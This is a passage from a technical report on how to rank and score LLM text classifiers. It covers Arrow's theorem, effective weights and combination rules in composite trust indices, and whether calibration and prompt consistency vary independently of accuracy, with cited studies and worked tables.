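Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same problem in a HELM leaderboard of multiple-choice exam questions. The task was question answering and the measures were accuracy, response time and reply length, so the result is evidence about ranking methods, not reliability. In world history, they ordered 15 models by average rank and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster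 than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5 and so lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 exam subjects.

Majority voting avoids this because it compares models two at a time and picks the one that does better on more measurements. But the results can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

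The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of merging rankings can always avoid such trouble. With three or more models, every method must sometimes do at least one of these things:

- fail to produce a consistent order
- go against a unanimous verdict
- let a third model affect the comparison of two others
- leave the decision to a single measurement

The theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real measurements may follow a simpler one. For example, it may be possible to line up the models so that, on each measurement, the results get steadily worse on either side of one best model. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measurements that Gordienko and colleagues show.

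Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. An index that adds up scores on fixed scales uses the size of each gap, so adding a model can't change how the index orders two others. But someone has to choose the scales and weights.

### Nominal and effective weights

The weight in the formula, or nominal weight, is easy to misread as the share of the result that a measurement determines. In the TCI, calibration has the largest weight, but R, the share of labels that survive rewording, produces most of the gap between the first and last models. Taking the published measurements from Ganiuly and Smaiyl at face value, despite their errors, the gap between GPT-4 and DeBERTa breaks down like this:

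| Measurement | Weight | GPT-4's advantage | Weight × advantage | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.0065 | 23% |
| Var(F1) | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.0012 | 4% |
| R | 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.0210 | 73% |

The models differ more than five times as much in R as in ECE, so R contributes more to the gap between them despite its smaller weight. This would reverse if the TCI divided ECE by the worst value, as the CRS does. With the same weights and models, calibration would then produce 87% of the gap, and GPT-4's lead would grow from 0.029 to 0.173.

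Statisticians call a measurement's real influence on an index its effective weight. It is the covariance between the weighted measurement and the index, divided by the variance of the index, and the effective weights add up to 1. Over all three phishing models, the effective weights are again about 23%, 4% and 73%, though three models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Correlation between measurements also affects their influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the others have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications explain 78% of the variation in the index and the others 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for the others, which doesn't follow from its formula.) If the dean standardises the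 scores to make the variances equal, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two each have a squared correlation with the index of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications.

A trust index would have this problem if it included one test each for typos, paraphrases, changed prompts and calibration. Even if the tests were unrelated, weighting them equally would give three-quarters of the total weight to changes of wording. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a method for ranking models by voting rules, includes an option that gives each group of tests the same total weight, however many tests it contains.

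In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) use a computer to search for weights that make each measurement as influential as the builder intended. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations between measurements often make this impossible unless some weights are negative.

It isn't always desirable either. In a weighted sum, the weights set the trade-off between components. Under the TCI's weights, a rise of one percentage point in ECE lowers the index as much as a fall of 1.67 points in R. For calibration to have five-thirds as much influence as R on the gap between GPT-4 and DeBERTa, it would need about nine times R's weight. One point of ECE would then lower the index as much as nine points of R, which few users of a phishing filter would accept. It is better to choose weights for the trade-off they set than for their effective weight,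 because the trade-off expresses what the user cares about, while the effective weight also depends on which models are tested. The 73% figure does mean that the index mostly reflects R, but it is not an error in the TCI.

### When weights change the winner

For X and Y, suppose the index subtracts a weighted average of the ECE and the share of changed labels from 1:

| Weight on calibration | Weight on consistency | Score of X | Score of Y |
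|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.930 | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.944 |

Y ranks higher with equal weights, but X ranks higher when calibration is weighted 0.8 to 0.2. They tie when calibration's weight is two-thirds, so someone who prefers X only has to argue for a higher weight than that.

*The problem with composite indicators*, a paper on hospital ratings, warns that changing the weights might give a hospital almost any rank, since few hospitals do equally well in every area. Equal weights need a justification too. NHS England weighted its patient survey questions equally because it had no robust evidence for any other weighting, but it had none for equal weights either. An American index of patient safety originally gave more weight to more common incidents, regardless of the harm they might do, so pressure ulcers had 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery.

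The rankings in the two published trust indices depend much less on the weights. The TCI's models rank in the same order on all three of its measurements, so no set of positive weights can change their ranking. Based on the ECE, robustness and AUROC figures that Salla and colleagues publish, changing the weights can reverse only one of the 45 pairs among the CRS's ten models, MiniMax-Text-01 and Llama 4 Scout. Scout moves ahead if robustness has more than 3.2 times the weight of discrimination.

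The index's top and bottom ranks are stable under two other sets of weights because its components agree with each other, though Salla and colleagues present this stability as a strength of the index.

### Combining the components

A weighted average lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another. Suppose a phishing filter is perfectly calibrated and has the same F1 on every run, but changes its label for one in five emails after light rewording. Its TCI is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, which is higher than DeBERTa's recomputed 0.927, even though DeBERTa changes fewer labels.

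The geometric mean allows less compensation than the arithmetic mean. It multiplies the n components together and takes the nth root. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A builder can also use only the lowest component score, which allows no compensation, or require a minimum for every component.

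Three more invented classifiers show how much this can matter:

| Classifier | Calibration | Consistency | Robustness | Average | Geometric mean | Worst component | All at least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.50 | No |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.65 | No |
| Even | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.78 | Yes |

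Ranking by the average puts the lopsided classifier first and the even one last. Ranking by either the geometric mean or the worst component reverses that order, and only the even classifier meets the minimum.

The rule for combining components matters less for X and Y. If the components are 1 − ECE and the share of unchanged labels, X has 0.98 and 0.88, and Y has 0.94 and 0.96. Y scores higher on the average (0.950 to 0.930), the geometric mean (0.950 to 0.929) and the worst component (0.94 to 0.88). The geometric mean is almost the same as the average when every component is close to 1, so using it in an index like the TCI would make little difference. Minimum standards can rule out both classifiers. A company that accepts an ECE of at most 0.05 and at most 10% changed labels would reject X for its changed labels and Y for its ECE.

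The effect of the rule for combining components also depends on how they are scaled. In the CRS, the stated formula makes calibration the lowest component for all ten models, so a worst-component rule would rank them by ECE alone. If calibration were scored as 1 − ECE, it would be the highest component for every model and would not affect that ranking. Under the stated formula, a geometric mean would give Falcon-7B a total of 0 however robust it was, because the model with the worst ECE always gets a calibration score of 0.

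In the OECD handbook's main example, an index of technology in 23 countries, some countries' ranks changed more with the rule for combining the indicators than with the weights. South Korea ranked between second and sixth under five ways of setting the weights. With equal weights, it ranked fifth by the arithmetic mean but sixteenth by the geometric mean.

Minimum standards suit failures that no other strength can make up for. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average in their agent study for a similar reason. But minimum standards don't rank the classifiers that pass, and with a cutoff of 0.70, a classifier scoring 0.69 fails while one scoring 0.71 passes, even if the difference is only noise. A company could use minimum standards to make a shortlist and an average to choose from it.

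### One score or a profile?

The best argument for a single score is that anyone choosing between two classifiers will trade calibration against consistency anyway. With only a profile, which reports each measurement separately, they may do this by instinct and leave no record. An index sets the weights in a formula that other people can see and dispute. A single number is also easier to act on, for example as a condition for releasing a new version of a classifier. Becker and colleagues add that rankings lead institutions to question their own standards.

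The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between people who value a single summary number and people who would leave a good set of indicators uncombined because they find any weighting arbitrary. It doesn't reject an index for lacking objective weights, as long as the whole process is transparent. But it warns that an index can hide serious failings and make the remedy harder to find.

Becker and colleagues cite an index of sustainability in which countries that did well on some indicators tended to do badly on others. The conclusion there was that the indicators should be shown side by side, not combined. The same would apply to trust indices if better-calibrated classifiers tended to be less consistent, as with X and Y, because an average would cancel out differences that a buyer needs to know about.

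An index is least reliable when its components conflict, and it adds little when they agree. In either case, researchers should publish the profile of component scores, because readers can use it to calculate an index with their own weights but can't recover the profile from an index.

### Checks that an index should publish

The OECD handbook recommends testing how far a ranking depends on each choice behind it. For a trust index, that would mean publishing:

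- the unscaled measurements and the exact formula, so that readers can recompute the scores
- the effective weight of each component
- the weights at which neighbouring models change places, such as two-thirds on calibration for X and Y
- the ranking under at least one other scale and one other combination rule
- the ranking after leaving out each model, and then each component, in turn
- the range of ranks for each model when the researchers resample the texts and repeat the runs

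Varying one choice at a time can miss combined effects, such as the one between the worst-component rule and the scale, so the handbook varies the choices together. A computer picks a scale, a set of weights and a combination rule at random, sometimes leaves out an indicator, and ranks the countries. After many repetitions, each country has a range of ranks. The average number of places that countries move from the original ranking measures how fragile the whole ranking is.

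Salla and colleagues ran some of these checks. They tried two other sets of weights, resampled their results 100 times and left out each dataset in turn. They report that no model changed group when they left out a dataset. They left other ways of scaling ECE for future work, but replacing their scale with 1 − ECE puts eight of the ten models in a higher group than the stated formula does.

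## Does calibration vary independently of accuracy?

Calibration is only partly independent of accuracy, and how independent it is depends on the measure. The Brier score mostly follows accuracy. ECE can rank models quite differently from accuracy, but if confidence stays the same, higher accuracy still lowers the ECE of an overconfident model and raises that of an underconfident one. Much of the evidence comes from question answering, because few studies of text classification compare more than three or four models.

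### How accuracy changes ECE

Suppose a classifier has the same confidence, q, in every answer and an accuracy of a. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is |a − q|. Two classifiers with identical confidence can then have different ECEs:

| Confidence in every answer | ECE at 80% accuracy | ECE at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

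In each row, the classifiers differ only in accuracy. The more accurate one looks better calibrated when both are overconfident (at 0.95 confidence) and worse calibrated when both are underconfident (at 0.75).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to classifiers whose confidence varies. Let m₁ be the mean confidence in right answers and m₀ the mean confidence in wrong ones. If the classifier is overconfident in every bin:

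ECE = m₀ − a × (1 − m₁ + m₀)

If a classifier's mean confidence is 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong, its ECE is 0.13 at 80% accuracy and 0.04 at 90%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.009, even though the classifier's mean confidence in its wrong answers doesn't change.

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference when every bin is overconfident or every bin is underconfident. In the 2026 phishing study by Malik and colleagues, four systems ranked in the same order on ECE as on accuracy. Adding each system's accuracy to its ECE gives 95.6%, 95.1%, 94.5% and 94.6%. If the systems were overconfident in every bin, these sums are their mean confidences, which would be almost identical. The ECE ranking would then add little to the accuracy ranking.

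### Llama-2 on two classification tasks

The Llama-2 comparison shows the opposite effect on a real classification task. On natural language inference, the largest model had the worst ECE and the best Brier score. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* also gives the accuracy and mean confidence of each fine-tuned model, which explain most of this:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | ECE |
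|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 10.9 points | 0.110 |
| Inference | 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 5.1 points | 0.055 |
| Inference | 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.6 points | 0.013 |
| Paraphrase | 70B | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.2 points | 0.005 |
| Paraphrase | 13B | 89.1% | 90.7% | 1.6 points | 0.017 |
| Paraphrase | 7B | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.4 points | 0.014 |

In every row, ECE is within 0.7 points of the difference between accuracy and mean confidence. On inference, all three models were underconfident, so higher accuracy made ECE worse. The 70B model was 5.6 points more accurate than the 7B model and 4.7 points less confident, so its higher accuracy explains slightly more than half of the extra gap between its accuracy and its confidence.

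The inference test set had about 10,000 sentence pairs, so a difference of almost ten points in ECE is far larger than noise. Temperature scaling may easily remove this difference, though.

On recognising paraphrases, the ECE order changes to 70B, 7B, 13B. Brier scores again follow accuracy, at 0.110 for the 70B model and 0.160 for both smaller ones. Older and much smaller BERT models also rank differently on the two measures. On inference, BERT-Tiny's ECE was 68% lower than that of the larger BERT-base, but its Brier score was 81% worse.

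These ECEs use the models' label probabilities. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. On inference, the 7B model's stated confidence averaged 99.0%, and every value fell in the top bin, so its ECE would be about 0.135. The 70B model's stated confidence averaged 89.8%, only 1.3 points below its accuracy. That gap is only a lower bound on its ECE, but it suggests that the 70B model could go from worst to best calibrated if stated confidence replaced label probabilities.

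This is good evidence that models can rank differently by ECE than by accuracy, even on text classification. But the three models come from one family and their order changes with the task, so it is weak evidence about how ECE and accuracy relate in general.

### The correlation across 26 chat models

Ren and colleagues tested the relationship on many more models in 2024. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. If a benchmark score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

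For calibration, they used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, which is question answering but close to classification. They reversed the calibration scores so that higher meant better, then compared the models' ranking on calibration with their ranking on accuracy. They did the same for base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and for image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

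| Models | Correlation of accuracy with RMS calibration error | Correlation of accuracy with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 26 chat models, MMLU | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| 27 base models, MMLU | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 15.2% | 98.5% |

A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Other question sets gave similar results, and so did adjusting the temperature.

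The two measures differ so much because the Brier score includes the refinement term, which depends heavily on accuracy, and RMS calibration error leaves it out. RMS calibration error still depends partly on accuracy, because it measures the gap between confidence and hit rate. The low correlation means that across these 26 models, differences in confidence and in the direction of the errors were large enough to hide most of the effect of accuracy.

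The 20.1% correlation is also imprecise. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval runs from −20% to 55%, so the true correlation could be zero or moderately positive. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because eight of the chat models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, and are not independent. All 26 also predate models that reason at length before answering.

The result is still strong evidence against using the Brier score to show that calibration is separate from accuracy. For RMS calibration error, it supports the weaker conclusion that accuracy was a poor guide to which of these models was better calibrated.

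### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues instead use what they call accuracy-controlled evaluation. They equalize the shares of right and wrong answers across two models, then compare calibration again. If the model that was better calibrated on the ordinary measure is now worse, they count a ranking reversal.

They compared smaller and larger versions of three model families: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B). They also compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, and the GPT-OSS models at high and low reasoning effort. None of the five datasets is a text-classification task:

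| Dataset | Questions | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 600 | Open-ended facts |
| TriviaQA | 1,500 | Open-ended facts |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Expert-level multiple choice |
| LiveBench | 200 | Reasoning problems |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,841 | Multiple choice in computer science, chemistry and physics |

The researchers obtained the model's confidence in three ways. They asked it for a number from 0 to 100, they showed it its own answer and took the probability of the token for "True", and they ran the question ten times and took the share of answers that matched the first.

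They then matched each pair of models in three ways:

- **By question.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This retained a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.
- **By reweighting.** They kept every question but gave the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight, until its weighted accuracy equalled the other model's.
- **By candidate answer.** They had both models rate the same pool of answers, which contained one from each model. This tests how well a model judges answers it is given, so it is a different task from rating its own.

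Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and matching by question as a check.

### A reweighting worked by hand

Suppose two invented classifiers each label 100 texts. The larger one gets 90 right and the smaller one 80.

| Classifier | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Right after reweighting | Wrong after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.98 | 72 | 6 | 64 | 12 |
| Larger | 0.85 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
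| Smaller | 0.95 | 54 | 6 | 54 | 6 |
| Smaller | 0.75 | 26 | 14 | 26 | 14 |

Before reweighting, the larger classifier looks better calibrated than the smaller one. Its hit rates are 72/78 = 0.923 and 18/22 = 0.818, and its ECE is 0.78 × 0.057 + 0.22 × 0.032 = 0.051. The smaller classifier's hit rates are 0.90 and 0.65, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

To bring the larger classifier down to 80% accuracy, each right answer gets a weight of 80/90 = 0.89 and each wrong answer a weight of 20/10 = 2. The weighted totals are 80 right and 20 wrong. Its hit rates fall to 64/76 = 0.842 and 16/24 = 0.667, while its confidence values stay the same:

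ECE = 0.76 × 0.138 + 0.24 × 0.183 = 0.149

The smaller classifier still has an ECE of 0.07, which is now the lower of the two, so the ranking reverses. The larger classifier was more confident in its mistakes than the smaller one was, so its ECE had been lower only because it made fewer of them.

### How often the rankings reverse

In all of the published comparisons, the larger model or the one with more thinking was also the more accurate. The tables in the paper by Yang and colleagues show how often it also had the lower ECE. With stated confidence, the counts are:

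| Comparison | Number | More accurate model has lower ECE | The same, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller models | 15 | 13 | 10, with 2 ties |
| More and less thinking | 20 | 14 | 2 |

The advantage of the larger models mostly survives reweighting in these results, while the advantage of thinking almost disappears.

The reversal rates that Yang and colleagues report vary with the source of confidence and the type of matching. They range from 0% to 53% for size and reach 65% for thinking. The 53%, which would be 8 of 15 comparisons, is their figure for stated confidence with reweighting, but their tables show only five reversals and two ties for that combination. The 65% is 13 of 20 comparisons and comes from repeated sampling with matching by candidate answer. That type of matching changes the task, so 60%, the rate for stated confidence with reweighting, may be a better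 headline figure for thinking.

The ties point to a problem in the tables. Reweighting should leave the less accurate model's score unchanged, and in most rows it does. But on GPQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B rises from 0.548 to 0.571, exactly the reweighted score of the 72B model. If the 7B model had kept its original score, the comparison would be a reversal instead of a tie.

The different ways of matching can also disagree. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and the 7B model 41.4%. Their ECEs for stated confidence were:

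| Comparison | 72B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0.206 | 0.328 |
| Reweighting | 0.400 | 0.328 |
| Matching by question | 0.276 | 0.270 |
| Matching by candidate answer | 0.186 | 0.284 |

The 72B model is clearly worse calibrated than the other model under reweighting, roughly equal when matched by question, and better calibrated when both models rate the same answers. These results make it hard to tell which model is better calibrated.

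Some reversals are noise, but too many persist under resampling to ignore. Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons across all pairs, datasets, sources of confidence, types of matching and both measures, and found 265 reversals. When they resampled the questions, 122 of these (17% of all comparisons) remained reversals in at least 95% of the resamples.

Reversals were generally much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points. They were also less common on MMLU-Pro, the largest dataset and one of the two closest to classification. Half of the combinations of model pair and confidence source on MMLU-Pro had no ECE reversal under any type of matching, compared with 21–25% on the other datasets. Both patterns suggest reversals could be rarer among text classifiers of similar accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

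Yang and colleagues tested only open models, so their results may not apply to commercial ones. They left for future work whether the accuracy-controlled rankings predict anything useful, such as which model is better at deciding when a person should check an answer.

### Is accuracy a distortion or part of calibration?

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so accuracy is part of what it measures. Yang and colleagues instead treat accuracy as a confounder, an outside factor that distorts the comparison. If two filters both give 95% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, the first one's confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. Someone who plans to use the confidence scores without adjusting them should prefer the first filter, whatever the reason for its lower ECE.

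Reweighting can even create a difference in ECE between two perfectly calibrated classifiers. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.90, while the other is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.80. Both have an ECE of zero. Reweighting the first to 80% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.10, while the second stays at zero. Reweighting the second to 90% accuracy instead would raise its ECE to 0.10 and leave the first at zero.

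Matching by question doesn't solve this. If the more accurate classifier is right on all 80 texts that the other gets right and on ten more, both are right on 80 texts and both are wrong on ten. Accuracy on those 90 texts is 88.9%, so the more accurate classifier has the lower ECE, 0.011 compared with 0.089.

The cause is an assumption that Yang and colleagues state in their appendix. They assume that if a model's accuracy changed, its confidence in its right answers would stay similar, and so would its confidence in its wrong answers. A well-calibrated model breaks this assumption because it should be less confident on harder questions. The assumption is more plausible for a model that states 95% confidence on almost every question.

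A reversal is therefore good evidence that the original ranking depended on accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the less accurate model is better calibrated. Ordinary ECE is the right measure for deciding whether to trust a classifier's confidence on texts like those in the test. Controlling for accuracy is more useful for finding out whether a new model is less confident in its mistakes or makes fewer of them. Researchers could help with both by also publishing mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

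### Chat tuning and reasoning

Calibration and accuracy are separate in at least one sense if training can change calibration without a matching change in accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models. Almost every chat model in their study has a base counterpart, so this largely compares the same models before and after chat tuning. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error did not change much.

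Chat tuning is a plausible cause of miscalibration because it rewards models for giving replies that people like rather than for giving accurate probabilities. But this result is an average over models from 2024 and earlier, and is weak evidence of how any particular model changed.

The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on the task. In the stated-confidence results from Yang and colleagues, more thinking reduced ECE in all 12 comparisons on GPQA, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, but in only two of eight on the factual questions of FreshQA and TriviaQA. Accuracy rose in all 20 comparisons.

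Qwen3-8B on LiveBench is the clearest case of calibration improving because accuracy did. Thinking raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 77.0% and cut its ECE from 0.554 to 0.160. After reweighting, thinking cut ECE only from 0.551 to 0.534, so the model was not much better at recognising its wrong answers.

On FreshQA, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 31.3% to 41.6% but worsened its calibration, with ECE rising from 0.376 to 0.528. The model's confidence must have risen by more than its accuracy. The effect is visible without controlling for accuracy, so it is stronger evidence than most of the reversals that calibration can vary independently of accuracy.

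When Yang and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling instead of using the numbers models stated, more thinking reduced ECE in only six of the 20 comparisons. A claim that reasoning improves calibration therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured and what kind of question was asked.

### Why one correlation is weak and the other strong

Yang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the tendency was much stronger in Yang and colleagues' study. They report a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and ECE, while Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 20.1%. The signs differ only because Ren and colleagues reversed their calibration scores, so that a higher score means better calibration.

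The two correlations differ mainly in what each point represents. Ren and colleagues use one point per model and compare models from different developers. Yang and colleagues correlate the gap in accuracy with the gap in ECE, so each of their points is a pair of models from the same family on one dataset. Eight pairs and five datasets give 40 points.

Six invented models, all overconfident in every bin, show how both results can be true at once:

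| Family | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller | 50% | 64% | 0.14 |
| 1 | Larger | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |
| 2 | Smaller | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 2 | Larger | 75% | 87% | 0.12 |
| 3 | Smaller | 65% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 3 | Larger | 85% | 96% | 0.11 |

Across the six models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is only about −0.2, because some families are much more confident than others. Within each family, the larger model has the lower ECE, and ECE falls more in families where accuracy differs more (the correlation between the two differences is −0.97). Comparing models within a family removes most of the difference in general confidence, which makes the effect of accuracy easier to see.

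The studies differ in other ways that could matter:

| | Ren and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 26 chat models from 2024 and earlier | Newer open models, some with thinking modes |
| Questions | One multiple-choice set | Five sets, two of them multiple-choice |
| Source of confidence | Probabilities of the answer options | Stated numbers, the probability of "True", and repeated sampling |
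| Measure | RMS calibration error | ECE |

The source of confidence is probably the most important of these. Stated confidence scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and if q is roughly the same for every model, accuracy mostly determines ECE. The probabilities of the answer options vary more between models.

Chance may also play a part. The 95% interval for the −0.67 runs from −0.81 to −0.45. With the sign reversed, it slightly overlaps the rough interval for the 20.1%. The 40 points come from only a few models, so the true interval is probably wider than the published one.

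The correlation of −0.67 could arise because more accurate models are also better at judging their own answers. It therefore doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the link is purely mechanical.

The weak correlation is more relevant when choosing between classifiers from different developers, so accuracy is a poor guide to which is better calibrated. Replacing a small model with a larger one from the same family will probably improve ECE if both are overconfident, but can make it much worse if they are underconfident, as happened with the 70B Llama-2 model on natural language inference.

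## Do consistency and robustness vary independently of accuracy?

Consistency is partly tied to accuracy, because a classifier that is almost always right can change few of its labels without becoming less accurate. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, since a classifier that is right on 99% of the original texts could lose any amount of that accuracy when someone rewords them. In the published results, more accurate models are usually more consistent, with some clear exceptions. They may also be more robust, depending on whether researchers measure accuracy after a change or the share of the original accuracy that remains.

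### How accuracy limits inconsistency

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts twice and is right on 95 of them each time. Each run makes five mistakes, so the mistakes fall on at most ten different texts, and the runs agree on at least the 90 texts that both label correctly. In general, two runs that are each right on a share *a* of the texts must agree on at least a share 2*a* − 1 of them.

| Accuracy of each run | Most labels that can change | Labels that change if mistakes are random |
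|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 2% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

The last column is 2a(1 − a), which assumes two possible labels and the same chance of a mistake on every text. Repeated runs of one prompt can't change more labels than this on average, because the second run's mistakes would have to tend to fall on different texts from the first run's. Classifier B, the mail filter that changed eight of its 100 labels at 95% accuracy, is close to this limit, so its mistakes are almost random. Classifier A was also 95% accurate but changed no labels.

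A classifier with low accuracy can be inconsistent, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a filter that labels every email as safe never changes a label, no matter how many emails it gets wrong.

These limits alone can produce a correlation between accuracy and the share of labels that change. Suppose the accuracies of many classifiers are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and each one's share of changed labels is a random number between zero and the figure in the last column. The correlation would then be about −0.56. An observed correlation of this size would therefore not show that accurate models have another quality that makes them consistent.

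### Rewording the prompt in five classification tasks

Errica and colleagues tested four LLMs from 2024 or earlier with 30 wordings of each task. They measured sensitivity, which is higher when labels vary more across the wordings, and averaged F1 over all the wordings. Their version of F1 equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label. The results for the two open models with the simplest prompt were:

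| Task | Labels | Llama-3-70B: F1 | Llama-3-70B: sensitivity | Mixtral-8x7B: F1 | Mixtral-8x7B: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 0.848 | 0.127 | 0.736 | 0.223 |
| CB (inference) | 3 | 0.920 | 0.018 | 0.672 | 0.203 |
| RTE (inference) | 2 | 0.569 | 0.157 | 0.814 | 0.195 |
| DBPedia (subject of a text) | 14 | 0.948 | 0.018 | 0.804 | 0.053 |
| Web of Science (academic field) | 7 | 0.627 | 0.043 | 0.606 | 0.112 |

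On Web of Science, Llama-3 mislabels 37% of the texts, but its labels are stable across wordings. If every text got a single stray label in 30 wordings, sensitivity would be about 0.075. Llama-3's sensitivity is lower, so it must give most of the texts it mislabels the same wrong label almost every time. On RTE, Mixtral is far more accurate than Llama-3 but also more sensitive.

Cases like RTE are the exception in these results. The researchers compared the two models on each task using three styles of prompt, for a total of 15 comparisons. In 13 of them, the more accurate model was also less sensitive, though sometimes by as little as 0.002. The other exception was CB with detailed label descriptions, where the sensitivities were almost equal (0.016 and 0.013).

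Across all 30 combinations of model, task and prompt style, the correlation between F1 and sensitivity is about −0.4. One reason it isn't stronger is that the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.03 between sensitivity and class consistency, but this doesn't show that either is independent of accuracy.

A developer can sometimes reduce sensitivity without improving accuracy. Adding one example per label to Mixtral's prompt for CB lowered its sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.017, but its F1 also fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.652. The same change to Llama-3's prompt for RTE improved both measures, lowering sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048 and raising F1 from 0.569 to 0.818.

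### Newer evidence from text labelling

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used them to classify the 500 TREC questions at temperature zero:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 6.8 points | 54.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% | 9.7 points | 39.2% | 75.6% |

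The more accurate model also varied less across prompts. The gaps in accuracy between the best and worst prompts mean that the answers under those two prompts differed on at least 26.2% of the questions for GPT-4o mini and at least 36.4% for Llama.

Liu found less variation when the models rated statements on a six-point scale of truthfulness, and suggests that LLMs are more stable on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. But the formula for graded labels counts close grades as partial agreement, so some of the extra stability may come from the formula. If the six grades are evenly spaced, two prompts that always produced neighbouring grades would have an agreement of 0.8.

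A better prompt can improve both accuracy and stability. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), fuller instructions raised LLaMA-3.1's mean accuracy on film reviews from 69.2% to 85.4% and reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. Combining prompts can also improve both. When Liu took the most common label from ten prompts, mean accuracy rose by about 9% and the standard deviation of agreement fell by 90%.

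Measured consistency also depends on how the prompt is reworded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. A study that tests only synonyms could therefore overstate a model's consistency.

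A very accurate classifier can give almost the same labels on every run, even at a temperature above zero. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), an LLM decided whether two product listings described the same product, at a temperature of 0.7. It gave identical answers on all five runs for 99% of a 200-pair sample, and the most common answer for each pair gave an F1 of 0.974 overall.

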